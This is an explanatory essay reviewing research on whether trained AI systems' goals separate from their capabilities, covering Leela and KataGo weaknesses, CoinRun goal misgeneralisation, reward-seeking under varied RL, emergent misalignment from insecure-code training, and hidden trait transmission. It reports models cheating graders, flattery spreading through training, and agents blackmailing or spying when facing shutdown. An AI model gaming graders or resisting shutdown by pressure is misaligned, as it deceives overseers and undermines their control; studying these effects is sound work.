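In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) worked out which move Leela's network would play if its calculation stopped at each layer. In many puzzles, the winning move ranked first at an intermediate layer, but later layers replaced it with a worse one. Some of the dropped moves were immediate checkmates. The researchers collected 8,648 of these "forgotten puzzles", repeated the earlier tests on them, and found that the look-ahead was working normally.

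In 87% of the forgotten puzzles the solution involves a sacrifice, and in 68% the network played a quiet move instead. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the later layers contain a general preference for safety. To test this, they adjusted the numbers in a late layer so that the network gave less weight to the opponent's threats. It then solved 71.7% of the puzzles it had forgotten. On a separate set of 10,000 puzzles, the adjusted network solved 519 puzzles it had previously missed but failed 129 it had previously solved, so the preference for safety sometimes helps.

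Training does not seem to have given the network a goal of playing safe instead of winning. When the researchers ran Leela's training search on the forgotten puzzles, the search gave the winning move 93% of its visits on average, so training would have reinforced the solution if such positions had come up. Leela's network, like AlphaZero's, also estimates the result of the game. In 97% of the forgotten puzzles, it correctly rated the position after the winning move above the position after the move it chose, so its choice of move did not follow its own estimate of who would win.

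Judged by the training objective, these are ordinary errors, and the full engine, given enough search, finds most of the moves that the bare network misses. But the result fits poorly with the picture of a trained system as a single goal with skills attached. Without search, Leela's network is a little like the program of competing routines that Arbital contrasted with real chess engines. It sometimes plays a cautious move instead of a winning one, even though caution is useful to it only as a way to win.

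Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that no trained model fully satisfies the objective it was trained on. They use a standard formula from learning theory, which splits the shortfall into parts that are never negative:

shortfall = optimisation error + estimation error + approximation error

Optimisation error arises because training stops before it has found the best settings. Estimation error arises because a model learns from a limited sample. Approximation error arises because a network of a given size cannot represent every way of playing. Leela's forgotten puzzles look mostly like estimation error, since positions like these probably never occurred in its training games. In practice all three errors are above zero, so Maier and colleagues are right that the shortfall never disappears.

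Falling short of an objective is different from pursuing another one. A pupil who gets 95% in an arithmetic test was not aiming to get the other 5% wrong. Errors are more suggestive of a different objective when they follow a pattern. Maier and colleagues mention a vision model that learned to recognise insects partly by the leaves behind them and failed when the background changed.

### How a weak program beats a superhuman one

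A superhuman Go program can still have large weaknesses after playing millions of games against itself. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained programs solely to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. Their best attack won all 1,048 games against KataGo playing without search, and 95.7% of games against KataGo running 4,096 simulations per move, a level they consider well beyond the best human players. Training the attacker took less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

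The attacker plays Go badly enough that amateurs beat it. It wins against KataGo by luring it into building a large ring of stones, which KataGo does not defend in time to prevent the capture of the whole group. Human experts have learned this method and used it to beat several superhuman programs.

Elo ratings cannot describe these results. If KataGo is rated 2,000 points above an amateur who reliably beats the attacker, the attacker must be rated more than 2,000 points below KataGo. Its expected score against KataGo is then less than 1/(1 + 10⁵) per game, or under one point in 100,000 games. It actually scores over 95,000. The first step of the argument from chess is that a strong engine reliably reaches won positions. This holds for trained programs against ordinary opponents, but a high rating does not show that it holds against every opponent.

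The evidence indicates that KataGo misjudged the board in these games rather than losing sight of its objective. Its network learned to predict who will win, and losing the ring badly hurt its chances of winning. More search, which applies the same objective to more positions, also helped KataGo. With 10 million simulations per move, the attacker's success rate fell, but only to 72%. If KataGo had been aiming for something else, such as large ring-shaped groups, searching further would have made it better at getting them.

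A different attack by the same researchers is harder to classify. A KataGo that does not search passes its turn while apparently far ahead, the attacker passes too, and the game ends. A human referee would remove the attacker's few hopeless stones from KataGo's territory. Under the computer rules the stones stay, and KataGo loses because it gets no points for that area. KataGo's developers had trained it under those rules, and the definition of a win never changed, even though KataGo seems to be playing by the human idea of winning. It had a habit of passing when ahead, and without a search it did not check how the game would end if it passed. When KataGo searched with only eight simulations per move, one version of this attack won just 15% of its games, although another version, which used more computation to predict KataGo's moves exactly, still won 88%.

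KataGo's developer then added games like these to its training. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that a retrained attacker still won 65% of games against the version from December 2023. The May 2024 version had trained further on such positions, but a new attacker beat it in 56% of games, even at 65,536 simulations per move. Humans handle these positions easily. KataGo's objective was correct throughout, yet its developer could not remove the weakness by training on examples of it. This is evidence against expecting a superintelligence to be competent at everything. It doesn't affect the orthogonality thesis, because a program can have winning as its goal and still have a blind spot.

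### The coin at the end of the level

In chess and Go, the rules determine the result of every game, so training never rewards something that merely resembles winning. Most training is less clear-cut. The standard example comes from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco et al., 2022), which used a simple video game called CoinRun. The player runs and jumps past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right end of the level, and the program earned its reward by touching it.

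The researchers then moved the coin. The program still ran and jumped expertly, but it often went past the coin and on to the end of the level. Two objectives had earned exactly the same reward throughout training:

| Where the coin is | Reach the coin | Reach the right-hand end |
|---|---|---|
| At the right-hand end, as in training | Full reward | Full reward |
| Somewhere else, as in the test | Full reward | Reward only if the coin happens to be on the way |

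This is goal misgeneralisation. The program's skill carried over to the new CoinRun levels, but the program used it to get to the wrong place, whereas KataGo lost because its skill failed while its objective stayed correct. A CoinRun program that could no longer jump would have been harmless. Langosco and colleagues found that moving the coin in even a small percentage of the training levels made the failure much rarer, because running to the right no longer brought the reward in those levels.

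The CoinRun program was motivated to reach the right-hand wall in the sense Redwood Research uses in its model of how training selects behaviour. In that model, a motivation is anything that helps to predict a system's choices, even something as simple as the rule that an opening bracket in code should have a closing one. A system can have many such motivations without a coherent long-term goal, so a sceptic can accept this description and still hold that the program only had a habit of going right.

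The experiment slightly strengthens the case for orthogonality by showing that a system can skillfully pursue an objective that no person chose or would want. But the program had no information about what its designers meant, while a language model often does. Whether that information affects what the model pursues depends on what its training reinforced.

### Which habits a reward spreads

Training makes some outputs more likely and others less likely, and anything that tends to accompany the favoured outputs spreads with them. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes this with the Price equation, which biologists use to calculate how the average of a trait changes from one generation to the next:

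change in the average trait = covariance of reinforcement and the trait

Reinforcement here means how much a training step changes the probability of an output. If each answer either has the trait or lacks it, and a share p of answers have it, the covariance becomes

p × (1 − p) × (average reinforcement with the trait − average reinforcement without it)

For example, suppose 20% of a model's answers begin with flattery. By chance, those answers contain more correct solutions than the rest, so a training step makes them 10% more likely on average and makes the rest 2.5% less likely. The share of flattering answers rises by 0.2 × 0.8 × (0.10 + 0.025) = 0.02, from 20% to 22%, even though nobody rewarded flattery. If the same thing happens at every step, the model will eventually flatter most of its users. The equation also implies that training of this kind cannot amplify a trait that never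 appears, because then p is zero.

In December 2026, Teun van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research published a related framework called Trait Selection Decomposition. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) presents it as a way to measure which training pressures make a trait more common, so that people can test arguments that have so far been qualitative. One of its predictions is that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward.

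A toy calculation shows why. Suppose training has 20 rounds, divided equally among several kinds of task. Each round doubles the weight of every strategy that earned a reward in it. Each kind of task has a trick that works only there and starts with a weight of 1. The general strategy of working out what the grader wants and providing it succeeds on every task but starts with a weight of only 1/1,024.

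| Kinds of task | Final weight of each special trick | Final weight of the general strategy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,048,576 | 1,024 |
| 2 | 1,024 | 1,024 |
| 4 | 32 | 1,024 |
| 20 | 2 | 1,024 |

The general strategy of seeking reward gains in every round of training, while each trick gains only when its own kind of task comes up. Enough variety in training can therefore make reward-seeking dominant by the end, however rare it is at the start. *Physics of RL*, an earlier essay with a more careful toy model, reaches a similar conclusion.

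However, variety alone does not favour reward-seeking over honest work. Doing what the user asked is also a general strategy, and it gains in every round the grader judges correctly. The two strategies earn different rewards only when the grader makes mistakes. If one round in 20 rewards a cheat and fails an honest attempt, honest work doubles 19 times and pleasing the grader doubles 20 times, so that one round gives pleasing the grader a two-to-one advantage. Variety helps developers, as moving the coin did in CoinRun, only if the intended behaviour scores best on the added tasks.

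Whether real training runs follow these models is still uncertain. Researchers measured a growth in reward-seeking in o3, but *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to replicate the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model, and did not find this growth. That was a course project on one model, so it does not refute the original result, but it suggests that reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers does not always have this effect.

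If the prediction about variety holds, it supports the critics who say that goals and intelligence develop together, though not in a way most of them would like. Developers use varied training to make models more generally capable, and the same training would also make models more likely to pursue reward. The two would develop together in practice, even though neither requires the other.

### Narrow lessons with wide effects

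The program in CoinRun learned something slightly different from what its designers intended, but a small amount of training can teach a language model something very different. Betley and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security holes and did not tell the user. They then asked the model questions unrelated to code. On a selected set of these, it gave malicious or otherwise misaligned answers about 20% of the time, while the original model almost never did. In examples recounted in Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization*, the model advised a bored user to try random expired medicines and named Hitler as its favourite historical figure.

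In a control experiment, training on the same insecure code did not have this effect when the users in the examples asked for it for a security class, which suggests that the code itself was not the cause. The model seems to have learned what kind of character would write such code without being asked, and then to have behaved like that character elsewhere. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* proposes that its own mechanism explains the effect, since malice may be a trait that accompanied the outputs that training reinforced.

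Some people in AI safety, including Yudkowsky, thought this might be very good news. If a few bad lessons could make a model bad in general, a few good ones might make it good, and developers would not have to cover every situation. OpenAI later tested this idea. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models* reports that researchers added a small amount of training in traits such as honesty and fairness to the usual process, and the model improved on 44 of 53 independent benchmarks. Training on health questions alone also reduced cheating on tasks unrelated to health.

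An experiment at Anthropic in August 2026 had a different result. Qi and colleagues trained a version of Claude on the worst tasks they could find, many of which were broken in ways that rewarded cheating. The model, nicknamed Hacker Opus, cheated often and inventively. Going by the earlier findings, it should have become malicious in general, but according to Astral Codex Ten, it was no worse than the ordinary model on alignment tests that did not involve hacking or grading. It refused to help with a terrorist plot or to escape onto the internet. When the researchers told it that it was being graded and made the grader visible, they could get it to do both.

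The results may differ because every bad example in the second experiment involved a task that looked like a graded test. The model could use that cue to learn to cheat on graded tests without learning anything about how to behave elsewhere. The examples of insecure code had no such cue. If this explanation is right, the improvement on 44 of 53 benchmarks is harder to interpret. Benchmarks are graded tests too, so a model might behave well on them because of the same cue that led Hacker Opus to cheat.

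In another experiment, the documents a model was trained on first affected what it learned from later training. Researchers in the Anthropic Fellows Program trained two identical models on the same statements of preference about cheese, such as liking cream cheese and not Brie de Meaux. According to The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why*, one model had first been trained on documents attributing these preferences to pro-American values, and the other on documents attributing them to a concern for affordability. Afterwards the first took more pro-American positions on policy, and the second preferred accessible products in art and fashion.

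The main experiment tested the same method on a model acting as an agent, which learns that its operators are about to shut it down and has a chance to commit blackmail or espionage. Reading documents that explained the model's intended values reduced the average rate of such behaviour from 54% to 7% in Qwen3-32B and from 68% to 5% in another model. The researchers have not tested whether the improvement would survive heavy reinforcement learning.

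The cheese experiment is the clearest evidence here for a practical form of orthogonality. The two models were equally capable and had the same examples to imitate, but they came to value different things. The insecure code experiment is evidence that understanding ethics does not protect a mind from bad values, because GPT-4o could have written a fluent essay on why its new advice was wrong. But the same results also count against the pessimistic view that developers can never influence a model's values beyond the cases they train on. Training can easily make these models' values better or worse, and the changes extend to situations the training did not cover.

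### Whether capable models come to agree

Critics of orthogonality who expect intelligence to shape values would predict that models' values vary systematically with their ability. *Utility Engineering* (2025), a study by Mantas Mazeika and colleagues, tested for such a pattern. It repeatedly asked language models to choose between pairs of outcomes and checked whether a single set of scores could account for all of a model's choices. More capable models gave more consistent answers. In the most capable ones, fewer than 1% of the sampled triples of outcomes produced circular preferences. Different models' scores also became more alike as capability increased.

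The first result is what we would expect from Taylor's obliqueness thesis, under which greater intelligence removes conflicts between an agent's preferences. It also has a more ordinary explanation. A model could have a fixed ranking of three outcomes but make random errors when comparing them.

| Chance of a slip in each comparison | Chance that the three answers form a circle |
|---|---|
| 50% (pure guessing) | 25% |
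| 10% | 9% |
| 1% | 1% |

A weak model misreads questions more often than a strong one, and that alone could make its preferences look circular. The apparent cycles would then disappear as its reading improved, even if its preferences stayed the same. Consistent answers also don't show that a model will act on them. *Utility Engineering* asks whether models are parroting opinions or have values that shape their decisions, but a model that accurately parroted a consistent person would also give consistent answers.

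The second result matters more for the dispute because orthogonality's critics expect values to converge as intelligence grows. But shared training data could produce the same result, since more capable models are better at reproducing what human writing contains. Suppose each yes-or-no question about values has one answer that is more common in the training texts. A weak model gives that answer 60% of the time and a strong one 95% of the time. Two weak models then agree on 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of questions, and two strong ones on 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5%. Agreement rises steeply with ability, although neither model has discovered anything about what is valuable. If the opposite answers had been more common in the texts, the strong models would have agreed just as often on those.

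Models can also acquire shared values by training on one another's output. In *Language models transmit behavioral traits through hidden signals in data*, which Nature published in April 2026, researchers told one model to love owls and had it write lists of numbers. A second model, trained only on those numbers, became more likely to name the owl as its favourite animal. The preference generally transferred only when the two models had started from the same or a closely matched base. Developers now train many models partly on the output of others, so two models from the same family may share a view that neither learned from human writing or reached by its own reasoning.

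The models with different opinions about cheese suggest how to separate these explanations. Their developers changed the training text but kept the models' ability constant, and the models' values changed. To show that intelligence itself makes values converge, someone would have to find that models trained on very different texts developed more similar values as they became more capable. The models in *Utility Engineering* shared too much training text to show that.
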